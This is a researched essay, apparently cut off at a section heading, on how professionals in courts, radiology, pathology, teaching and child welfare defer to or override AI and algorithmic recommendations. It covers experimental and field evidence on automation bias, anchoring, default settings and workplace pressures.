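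The expert did not mention AI in her original report. She later explained that she had used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to organise information and help with drafting, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account of the case, *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026). She said that Copilot had not done any analysis or formed conclusions, and that she had verified all the content. In court she said that it had generated one entire report from her notes. Two later reports contained Copilot's comments on the drafts, including one that recommended a version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge took the presence of such comments to show that human oversight had been inadequate.

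Judge Flexman saw no significant issue with using Copilot in a closed system for transcription, grammar and spelling. He accepted that there was a sliding scale between help with presentation and AI authorship, that the two were not always easy to tell apart, and that the source material was the expert's own. But AI had generated the report's analysis, subheadings, layout and development, and after hearing her give evidence, he found that its tone and language differed markedly from hers. This left a significant gap between her voice and opinion and the document before the court.

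The judge's concern would stand even if the conclusions were the expert's own, as she claimed. An expert opinion includes reasons, and a court deciding whether a relative can care for a traumatised child needs to know which facts the expert relied on and how much each one mattered. If the expert's notes already contained those reasons, Copilot only arranged them. But if the notes contained only observations and a recommendation, and Copilot supplied the argument connecting them, the expert was adopting reasons she had not worked out herself. She might sincerely agree with them, but she would be cross-examined on an argument she had first seen in the draft.

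Comparing drafts made from the same notes could show where a tool goes from wording a professional's judgement to replacing it. A teacher might type "works hard, weak on fractions, quiet since Easter" into a chatbot and ask for a school report. One draft recommends extra maths lessons. Another suggests that the parents talk to their daughter about how she is feeling. If the teacher would have signed whichever draft came first, the software has determined which problem the parents hear about.

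Family court rules require an expert to identify anyone who carried out a test, examination or interview used for the report. The judge thought that using AI could be similar to involving a third party in this way, depending on how the expert used it. But a court cannot question Copilot, as it could a human assistant, about why something was included. In another 2026 case, *Abbott v MOD*, the High Court declined to give weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output because it could not understand or question how the tool had reached its results.

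In the Cornwall case, the judge placed no significant weight on the expert's evidence, both because she had used AI and because her written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought. The judgment therefore doesn't show how much the use of AI alone would have damaged her evidence. It was also unclear whether other faults in the reports came from the AI or from the original notes. Although the court had the documents and could question their author, it could not fully separate her work from the software's. A manager with ten assessments to approve in a morning is much less likely to be able to do so.

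The judge referred to January 2026 guidance from the Academy of Experts, which classes using AI to generate substantive content as high risk and using it to summarise information or correct grammar as low risk. After the Ada Lovelace study, the low-risk rating for summaries looks too generous. Summarising a document that everyone in the case holds is fairly safe because anyone can check the summary against it, but summarising a private conversation is much less safe when the recording will disappear within a month.

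In its final report of 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed rules that depend on how an AI tool affects the evidence. Experts would have to declare any use of AI that generated or influenced the substantive content of their reports, while witnesses of fact would have to certify that AI had done neither, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The council's definition of generating content includes modifying it, even unintentionally, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026). These are recommendations for civil cases, so they would not have applied to the Cornwall expert.

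"Influenced" covers much more than authorship. Under an equivalent rule for care assessments, the social worker who accepted "Independent on stairs" might have to declare that the draft influenced her. But she could do so only if she knew it had, and she may believe that she would have written the same words herself.

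## Recommendations that replace a first judgement

Many tools recommend a specific decision, such as to biopsy a lesion, visit a family that day or give an essay 12 out of 20, whereas a drafted note leaves the decision to its reader. A professional who has already made up her mind can compare the recommendation with her own judgement. If she sees the recommendation first, she may never form her own view, and then nobody learns that she would have disagreed.

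### Errors of commission and omission

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because software marked a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the tool did not prompt her, as when a radiologist passes a mammogram as normal because the software left a cancer unmarked. Like details missing from a drafted note, omissions are probably harder to catch, because a mammogram with an unmarked cancer looks like the unmarked mammograms that are normal.

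Anchoring is a different effect, in which a starting figure pulls a later estimate towards it. Suppose a pathologist would have estimated the share of tumour cells on a slide at 30%, but the software's figure is 60%. She examines the slide, thinks 60% is too high and settles on 45%. A count of overrides would include this case because she rejected the recommendation, but the software has still moved her estimate by 15 percentage points.

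Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat automation bias and anchoring as separate effects. Their 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages once alone and once with AI, so any shift could be measured from a first judgement. The two effects can be about equally common. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and in cases where the AI was deliberately discordant, automation bias occurred in 36.1% and anchoring in 33.9%. Adding a visual explanation of the AI's output roughly halved both. However, six readers is a very small sample, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians to tell right output from wrong.

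### When deferring is reasonable

Accepting a tool's answer is often sensible. Suppose a doctor gets a yes-or-no question right in 80 cases out of 100, a tool gets it right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, with the tool right in 18 and the doctor right in eight. If she cannot tell which eight, she should defer in all 26, because she will then be right 90 times instead of 80.

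She can do better if she sometimes knows something the tool does not. If she examined the patients and can recognise four of her eight, she can reach 94. But she has to know that she disagrees, and she will lose those four if she reads the tool's answer first and then looks for reasons to support it.

Doctors can also defer too little to automated advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access helped so little, but the physicians plainly did not adopt everything the model produced. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is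 more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

Professionals who change their answer after seeing a tool's recommendation may be deferring to it, or they may have looked again and seen something they had missed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) explained why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. BI-RADS is the standard scale for classifying how suspicious a breast image looks. When residents changed the BI-RADS category, some said that the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

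### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known experiment on wrong advice is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For readers with moderate experience, the two figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. The most experienced group held up better, but its accuracy still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

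These figures compare accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after right advice, so the drop includes any benefit from the right advice. If inexperienced readers would have scored 60% alone, wrong advice lowered their scores by about 40 points, not 60. The effect may also have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

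Training is an obvious remedy, and Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had already been trained in using AI. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases.

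Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's cases had flawed recommendations, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points, if the other cases were unaffected. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The course did not fully protect physicians from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

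*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), describes a Turkish simulation in which experience seemed to protect radiology residents almost completely from wrong AI estimates. Twenty residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version. Among residents in their first three years, the share of correct recommendations for what to do next fell from 77.3% with sensible estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones, and for malignant cases it fell from 92% to 48%. Among residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, the overall share went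 from 90.7% to 89.3%.

Very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study did much worse than these advanced residents, possibly because the simulation described the findings in words. A resident who reads a description of a typical cancer can use her training to see that a low risk estimate must be wrong, but a radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow has no such description. It is also unclear how many of the junior residents' mistakes the AI caused. Even when given sensible estimates, they put only 44% of malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group, so they would presumably have made some of the same mistakes without the AI.

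### Cancers the software left unmarked

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied errors of omission with a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again with AI six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with AI.

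Eye-tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on these cases slightly less often with AI (0.44 fixations a second) than without it (0.47). This change was small compared with the drop in the number of cancers they found. Some readers may have looked at the right place and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

However, in the 14 cases where the software marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the women with AI, compared with 21% before, so they were not simply obeying it. Both this improvement and the drop in cancers found would be expected if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. All ten used AI in that round, so something else could have made them more cautious. Still, the lack of marks on most of the image could have reassured them.

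AI support can also direct attention usefully. RSNA (2025) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy in detecting breast cancer and helped them devote more attention to suspicious areas. Both results make sense if software draws attention to whatever it marks, since readers would then be more likely to detect the cancers it finds and to overlook some of those it misses.

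### Suggested marks

For a teacher, the recommendation may be a mark. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between human and AI total scores on handwritten university exams. A high correlation does not mean that the scores match. It would be 1 even if the AI gave every student two marks too many, which is enough to change a student's grade on a 20-mark exam. The paper therefore recommends that a human review every grade before it becomes official.

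Anchoring could weaken this safeguard for students near a grade boundary, whom it is meant to protect. Suppose the AI gives 12 to a script that the teacher would have given 10, and the higher grade starts at 11. She reads the script, thinks 12 is generous and gives it 11. She has reviewed the work and lowered the mark, but the student still gets the higher grade because of the AI's suggestion. Generous suggestions are plausible, since the same paper cites a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 marked 3.1 percentage points higher than teachers on average.

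Teachers' own marks are an imperfect standard. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) points to evidence of racial and gender bias in marking, and of a halo effect, in which earlier experience of a student affects the mark. It suggests using inconsistencies between human and AI marks to detect such problems. This works well if the teacher and the AI mark separately. Once the teacher has seen the AI's mark, close agreement could mean that she would have given a similar mark anyway or that she moved hers towards the AI's.

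Both papers compare human marks with AI marks, but neither tests how much seeing a suggested mark changes the mark a teacher gives. Researchers could test this by giving teachers the same scripts with different suggested marks. The radiology experiments make some effect plausible, but they cannot show how large it would be for essays, which have no equivalent of a later biopsy to establish the right answer.

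### Specialists who read the report first

In one trial, doctors saw an AI's suggestions before meeting their patients, with no detectable effect on their notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, patients were randomly assigned to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or not use it. PreA asked about their symptoms and produced a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report immediately before the consultation.

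If the specialists had copied what they had just read, their notes should have differed from notes on patients without a report. The researchers trained a classifier on two thirds of a sample of 876 notes and tested whether it could tell assisted notes from unassisted ones in the rest. Its F1 score was 0.57 (P = 0.81). F1 combines the share of notes labelled "assisted" that were assisted with the share of assisted notes that the classifier found, and a perfect score is 1. Tossing a coin for each note would also score about 0.57, since 576 of the 876 notes were assisted. The researchers also found no significant difference in the numbers of diagnoses, tests or treatments.

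This trial deserves more weight than any of the reader experiments as evidence of what happens in ordinary practice. The patients were real, the doctors were busy, the researchers had planned the analysis in advance, and nobody had planted errors in the advice. The trial suggests that doctors can see a recommendation first without simply adopting it, at least when they must then question the patient and write the note themselves. It may have helped that the specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so they could not paste it into their notes.

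But the classifier could find only differences that formed a pattern across many notes. Suppose PreA's report leads one specialist to diagnose gastritis instead of acid reflux, and leads another to do the reverse. Both patients receive a different diagnosis than they would have without the report, but the notes as a group look the same.

In the assisted cases, the specialists' notes agreed with PreA's report on diagnosis 66.7% of the time, on medical history 65.8% and on tests 70.7%. They disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and the remaining notes left the item blank. Where a comparison was possible, specialist and report agreed more than 90% of the time. That could reflect PreA's influence, or it could mean that both recognised common complaints. Having the control patients use PreA too, but hiding their reports from the specialists, would help separate these explanations. If the notes matched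 the hidden reports just as often, PreA was probably changing very little.

Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 said they valued its preliminary diagnoses. They may have meant that the suggestions helped them reach the same answer faster, since consultations with PreA were 29% shorter. The published analysis doesn't separate the cases where PreA was wrong, so it is not direct evidence against the laboratory findings about wrong advice.

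### From the laboratory to the clinic

Experimenters need plenty of errors because they have each reader for only a few hours. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases in the Dratsch study, and the software had erred in 28 of Taib's 60. Sánchez notes that the Dratsch rate far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. The same susceptibility does far less damage when errors are rare. A radiologist who accepts 80% of wrong suggestions would accept 240 errors in 1,000 cases if 30% of suggestions were wrong, but only 16 if 2% were wrong.

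She could also be more or less susceptible at work. As in the simulation of drafted replies to patients, frequent errors may make readers more alert than usual, but the lack of a real patient may make them less careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The study materials also differ from practice. Dratsch's AI was simulated, so readers could not learn where a real product tends to fail. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a consultation, a doctor can ask another question, and the patient's answer may show that the tool's suggestion was bad.

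Evidence from clinical use is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians rejected most computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from heart tracings, but accepted a quarter of them. These errors of commission led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases. In the MASAI screening trial, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Radiologists may have missed some cancers that the software left unmarked, but the extra cancers it helped them find outnumbered any missed this way.

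Good results in one programme do not guarantee good results elsewhere. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recalls that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of detection software, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. He partly blames the way radiologists read alongside the software. His first advice to residents is to form their own reading before opening the AI output, which amounts to independent-first working.

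### How good advice reduces checking

A tool that keeps being right gives a professional a reason to stop checking it. Suppose she starts with no idea how reliable it is. Laplace's rule of succession, from probability theory, puts the chance that the next answer is wrong at 1/(n + 2) after n correct answers in a row. Suppose a check takes five minutes and she would spend up to 100 minutes to avoid an error. Checking is worth the time while the chance of an error is above 5%. After ten correct answers the chance is one in 12, or about 8%, so she keeps checking. After 19 it is one in 21, just under 5%, and she stops.

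This is reasonable given what she has seen, but once she stops checking, she learns little more about the tool. She will never find out about most of its later mistakes, so she may count them as further successes. She also makes her estimate as if all cases were alike. Nineteen correct answers about routine patients are weak evidence that the tool will be right about the next patient, who has two illnesses with overlapping symptoms.

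The studies described here did not observe this decline in the field. Dratsch's readers all began with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much that opening run mattered. Taib's readers used AI in only one round. The PreA trial recruited patients for less than three months and compared groups of patients rather than a specialist's first and last weeks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes an editorial on Taib's study in which the radiologists Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess called for studies of how people's interaction with AI changes during real-world use.

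## Time, targets and the cost of disagreeing

A professional can form her own view, see that a recommendation is wrong and still accept it because accepting it is easier. If agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a form, a call to a supervisor and an awkward conversation at the next review, most recommendations will stand. The employer has then made them close to binding, even if its policy calls them advisory and no manager ever contradicts that policy.

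People who make it harder to disagree with a tool usually have other purposes. An IT team adds a compulsory text box so that auditors can see why staff departed from a score. A manager asks supervisors to approve exceptions so that new staff don't make them carelessly. Each measure is sensible, and people can introduce it without thinking of it as a choice about whether staff or the tool decides.

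### How many overrides fit in a day

Suppose a social worker gets 30 cases a day. Agreeing with the tool takes 1 minute and an override takes 12, because she has to write reasons and get approval. Overriding all 30 would take six hours, but she also has visits and phone calls, which leave her two hours for these decisions. Agreeing with everything would take 30 minutes. Each override adds 11 minutes, so the other 90 minutes are enough for eight overrides.

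If the tool is wrong in 12 of the 30 cases, she has to let at least four mistakes through, however good her judgement is. The maximum number of overrides is (T − na) / (d − a), rounded down, where T is the minutes available, n is the number of cases, and a and d are the minutes needed to agree and disagree. In the same two hours, she has time for seven overrides with 40 cases and five with 60. Her highest possible override rate falls from 27% with 30 cases to 8% with 60, although the tool, the policy and the form do not change.

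This assumes she already knows which recommendations are wrong. If reading a file properly takes another three minutes, checking all 30 would use up the spare 90 minutes and leave no time to override anything. If she checks 15, she has time for four overrides, but she accepts the other 15 without reading the files.

The pressure to agree arises because disagreeing takes longer. If both took four minutes, the 30 cases would still fill two hours, but she would save no time by agreeing. Heavy workloads can also make workers use the tool less, because a hurried worker may not bother with a score that takes time to look up.

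### Approval and blame

A social worker who needs a supervisor's approval to override a tool has to wait for it, and by her ninth request in a week she may also worry that she looks difficult or unsure of herself. If a dashboard shows that she overrides the tool twice as often as her colleagues, she may have to explain that too, even if she was right every time.

Suppose a professional receives one unit of blame for a wrong decision if she followed the tool, because she can point to the recommendation, and five units if she overrode it. If the chance that the tool is wrong is p, she receives p units of blame on average for following it and 5(1 − p) for overriding it. She minimises her blame by overriding only when p is above five sixths, or about 83%, so she would follow the tool even if she was 80% sure it was wrong. If she considered only her client, and both kinds of mistake did equal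 harm, she would override whenever p was above 50%.

Fear of blame can also make it easier to disagree with a tool. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes two mistakes that staff on a child maltreatment hotline can make. A needless investigation burdens a family, but a missed case can end in a child's death. A worker who investigates despite a low score has little to fear if she finds nothing, but dismissing a call despite a high score will be much harder to defend if someone later hurts the child.

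### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has an unusually well-documented tool. Its child welfare hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Call screeners either "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the report. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of child abuse, but the county has discretion over reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use, which make up about four fifths of the total. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20 to help with these discretionary reports.

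According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, which is narrower than the danger to the child. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped this because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The department's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". But harm can go unreported, and a removal depends partly on what the agency and the court choose to do. A screener may therefore have good reason to disagree even with an accurate score. For example, a family with a long history might well face a removal one day, although today's caller has described nothing that calls for a visit.

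At first, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a screener could still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). A footnote in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) calls the flag "auto screen-in" and describes an investigation as the default, which staff could reject. Staff followed 61% of these flags between December 2016 and November 2018.

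When the county replaced the model in late November 2018, it also introduced a "high-risk protocol" for scores of 18 to 20 in households with a child under about 16. The screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the number, and the software sets the decision to "screen in" unless an intake supervisor overrides it. A "low-risk protocol" sets the decision to "screen out" in the same way. It originally applied to scores of up to 10 if all the children were aged 12 or over. In October 2019 the county extended it to scores of up to 12 if all the children were aged 7 or over.

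Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) report in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* that the county meant the protocols to "regularize and standardize" most decisions about these two groups. The county therefore decided to give the score more authority over these families, and it published the rules. It is less clear whether it also decided how strongly the defaults would bind in practice. On its public web page, the county says the tool is meant to "support, not replace, professional judgment" and does not mention the defaults.

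### What happened under the firmer defaults

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared decisions made before the county had any tool with decisions made after October 2019. They used about 31,000 records from the first period and 20,000 from the second, and calculated the scores the earlier children would have received. Among children in the high-risk protocol group, the share screened in rose from 51% to 82%, or from 56% to 77% after adjusting for differences between the children. In the low-risk protocol group, the adjusted share fell from 33% to 26%.

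Children just below the high-risk protocol mostly scored 15 to 17, and the software displayed their score with the label "High" but set no default. Their adjusted screen-in rate went from 53% to 52%. If the rate had risen under the protocol mainly because high scores persuaded screeners, it should have risen for this group too, so the default probably explains much of the increase. However, the county can investigate only so many families, and the extra investigations of the highest-scoring children may have displaced some in this group. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, or know what would have happened without the pandemic.

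Supervisors still used their right to override. Staff screened out 18% of the children in the high-risk group and screened in 19% of those in the low-risk group, against the default in both cases. If fear of missing a dangerous case dominated, staff would probably have overridden the default much more often for low-risk children than for high-risk ones. The similar rates are only weak evidence against that idea, because the two groups of families are so different.

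The remaining overrides may have been better chosen. Among the highest-risk children whom staff screened out, the share removed by courts within 180 days fell from 7.1% before the tool to 2.8% afterwards. Among the highest-risk children whom staff screened in, it fell proportionally much less, from 12.4% to 9.3%. These figures are unadjusted, and the pandemic may have affected removals. Still, a supervisor who finds overrides burdensome has reason to save them for the clearest cases, as the caseworkers do in Pokharel and colleagues' model of homelessness services.

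When staff follow a default, some of the burden falls on families. About half of the investigations in the high-risk group led to no services. The investigators never see the score, so they were not simply reacting to it. A visit that leads to no services may have been worth making, since nobody could be sure beforehand, but it still intrudes on the family.

Whether the racial gap in screen-in rates narrowed or widened depends on how it is measured. The adjusted gap between Black and white children narrowed from 5.0 percentage points to 3.4. The unadjusted gap widened from 6.7 points to 13.5, because the rate for Black children rose from 49% to 57% while the rate for white children rose only from 42% to 43%. The adjusted figures compare children in the same risk category, so they leave out any gap that arises because one group has more children in the high categories. That omitted gap matters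 more as defaults make decisions follow the score more closely.

There is also some direct evidence that the effort of disagreeing deters people. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed Allegheny's screeners for a 2022 study. As the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises it, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, and some were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Screeners didn't know how the tool weighed the data, and staff tried rerunning it with slightly different information to find out. Interviews cannot show how many decisions the pressure or the extra work changed. The department concludes from the research as a whole that screeners have used the tool prudently.

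### When the software showed the wrong scores

In the months after the tool's launch, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score because database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the family's history. Most of the errors were small, but some moved a family across the threshold for a mandatory screen-in. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors themselves, but the fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study what staff did when the software was wrong. Using data on 11,802 referrals, they recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores shown to staff and the decisions that followed.

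The tool clearly changed which families the county investigated. Before it was introduced, staff screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label on a correct calculation. Afterwards they screened in 71% of such cases, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%.

But decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores shown on screen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right, because once cases were screened in, investigators accepted more than half of those that should have had a higher score for services, and only 15% of the others.

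Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases with the mandatory label for investigation. They overrode the label more often when it was wrong, but still screened in 57% of those cases. Outside the highest band of scores, overestimates made no such clear difference to decisions. This fits the idea that people find it easier to override a tool in the direction of caution. Another possible explanation is that a troubling phone call alerts a screener to a score that is too low, while few calls contain anything that would prove a family safe.

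De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners coped because they had heard the allegation and could still open the full administrative records, which contained the history missing from the score. They also had time to look, and they had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. However, the fault did not affect families at random, and it may have been easiest to notice in those whose long records contradicted a low score.

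The data end in December 2017, nearly a year before the high-risk protocol began. Under that protocol, screeners don't see the number, so they can't notice when it looks odd. A recent recruit may also never have screened a call without the tool. The study cannot show whether a recruit working under the protocol would catch the same mistakes.

### A score without a default

A randomised trial in Colorado tested a similar score under much looser conditions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 children whose households came to the attention of one county's child protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams that decided whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of households, while the same software showed no score for the rest. Teams of about six people heard the allegation read aloud, then looked at the score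 if there was one, and discussed the case until they all agreed.

Staff did not have to follow the score, and no threshold triggered an investigation. Managers encouraged them to consult the tool, and training used examples to show when they should depart from the score. For instance, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation whatever the score. Staff had also contributed to the tool's design and knew what data it used. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions, which shows that staff will use a tool even when it is voluntary.

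Children in the group with scores were later 29% less likely to go to hospital with an injury, a fall of six percentage points. The county did not investigate more families overall or shift its investigations towards children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, they could concentrate on what it left out, such as the new allegation and which adult had custody. Access to the tool therefore improved results without its score replacing anyone's judgement.

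Grimon and Mills also estimated what would happen if the county had to investigate every child above a certain score. They concluded that this was unlikely to help, because staff who saw high scores were already identifying the children who would come to little harm. This is only moderate evidence against a firm default like Allegheny's. No group of families in the trial faced such a rule, so the result is a calculation from the trial's data, and the estimates that compare staff with the algorithm alone are imprecise.

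The main result deserves more confidence, with some reservations. The researchers limited their hospital analysis to children referred in the trial's first year, a restriction they had not planned in advance, though they report that the results hold for the full sample. They also found that the score reduced disparities for Black children, but the county recorded only 3.6% of the sample, about 170 children, as Black.

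### Targets, bulk denials and the Polish job centres

A numerical target can discourage staff from disagreeing with a tool, even when the form for doing so is short. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, part of the American company UnitedHealth, had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the forecasts made by nH Predict, and later within 1%. This software forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. If such a target applied to the average across 20 patients with forecasts of 20 days each, 1% would allow four extra days in total. One patient whose hip healed slowly could use all four, leaving none for the other 19.

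UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit by patients and their families to proceed.

An organisation can also encourage staff to agree with a tool by making agreement almost effortless. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, after software found a mismatch between treatment and diagnosis. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna disputed the report and described the software as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors who signed the denials cannot have judged each patient's case, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

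From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Clerks may have agreed with most profiles, but critics of the system also pointed to their lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors, both of which could discourage them from making changes. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

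The two American accounts rely largely on internal documents and former employees, and both companies contest them. They illustrate well how pressure can work, but Allegheny's data are stronger evidence of how much it changes decisions.

### Changing the answer by changing the input

Some professionals avoid the time an override takes by changing what they enter. Suppose a caseworker must score a family's needs on a form, and the total determines how much support the family gets. She thinks the result is too low. An appeal would take her an afternoon, but she can raise "conflict at home" from 2 to 3 in a few seconds. The software then recommends the support she wanted, and the record shows that she agreed with the recommendation.

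*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier fieldwork, that child welfare caseworkers get round errors by gaming a tool's inputs as well as by overriding its output. The caseworker in the example keeps her authority over this family's case, but she has also put a false score in the file, where the next worker may believe it.

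*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and feed it to algorithms. When the systems worked badly, caseworkers had to do extra work, which the researchers call repair work, to get disrupted decisions and procedures back on track. They did this under organisational pressure and with little time. A faulty tool can therefore take up professionals' time even when they reach the decision they wanted.

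Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool that led to better outcomes for families. It centred on the caseworkers' own decisions, and the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. Managers could easily leave this investment out of a business case if they count only the staff time saved.

### What separates resistance from compliance

To disagree with a tool, professionals need information that does not come from it. Allegheny's screeners had the phone call and the original records, and the Colorado teams had heard the allegation before they saw a score. Without such information, making overrides easier would achieve little. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim has no time to gather it and so would not disagree more often.

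Requiring approval does not seem to be enough to stop people from overriding a tool. Allegheny's staff screened out about a third of the cases with a mandatory label in 2016 and 2017, although each one needed a supervisor's agreement. A supervisor can accept the reasons for an exception, but under a target, a justified exception counts the same as a careless one, and a supervisor who agrees with her colleague may have to meet the same target. Targets therefore probably produce more compliance than approvals do, though the studies of Allegheny and Colorado did not test targets.

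Workers' willingness to disagree with a tool also depends on whether their employer expects them to. The Colorado county trained its staff with cases in which the score was misleading, so a worker who overrode it was following her training. If managers treat each override as a mistake, the same worker needs to be much surer of herself before she disagrees.

Making it easy to disagree with a tool also has risks. Grimon and Mills cite research in which judges overrode risk scores in ways that were less lenient towards Black defendants. An employer that asks for a written reason may be protecting clients from such overrides, and the request is justified if it deters more bad overrides than good ones.

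None of these studies varied how hard it was to disagree with the tool while keeping the tool the same. Allegheny's rules would allow a similar comparison. Families scoring 17 and 18 have nearly the same predicted risk, but normally only those scoring 18 are investigated by default, and a supervisor must waive the default to prevent it. If screeners investigate families scoring 18 far more often than those scoring 17, the default is the likely reason.

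## Whether professionals lose the skill to decide unaided

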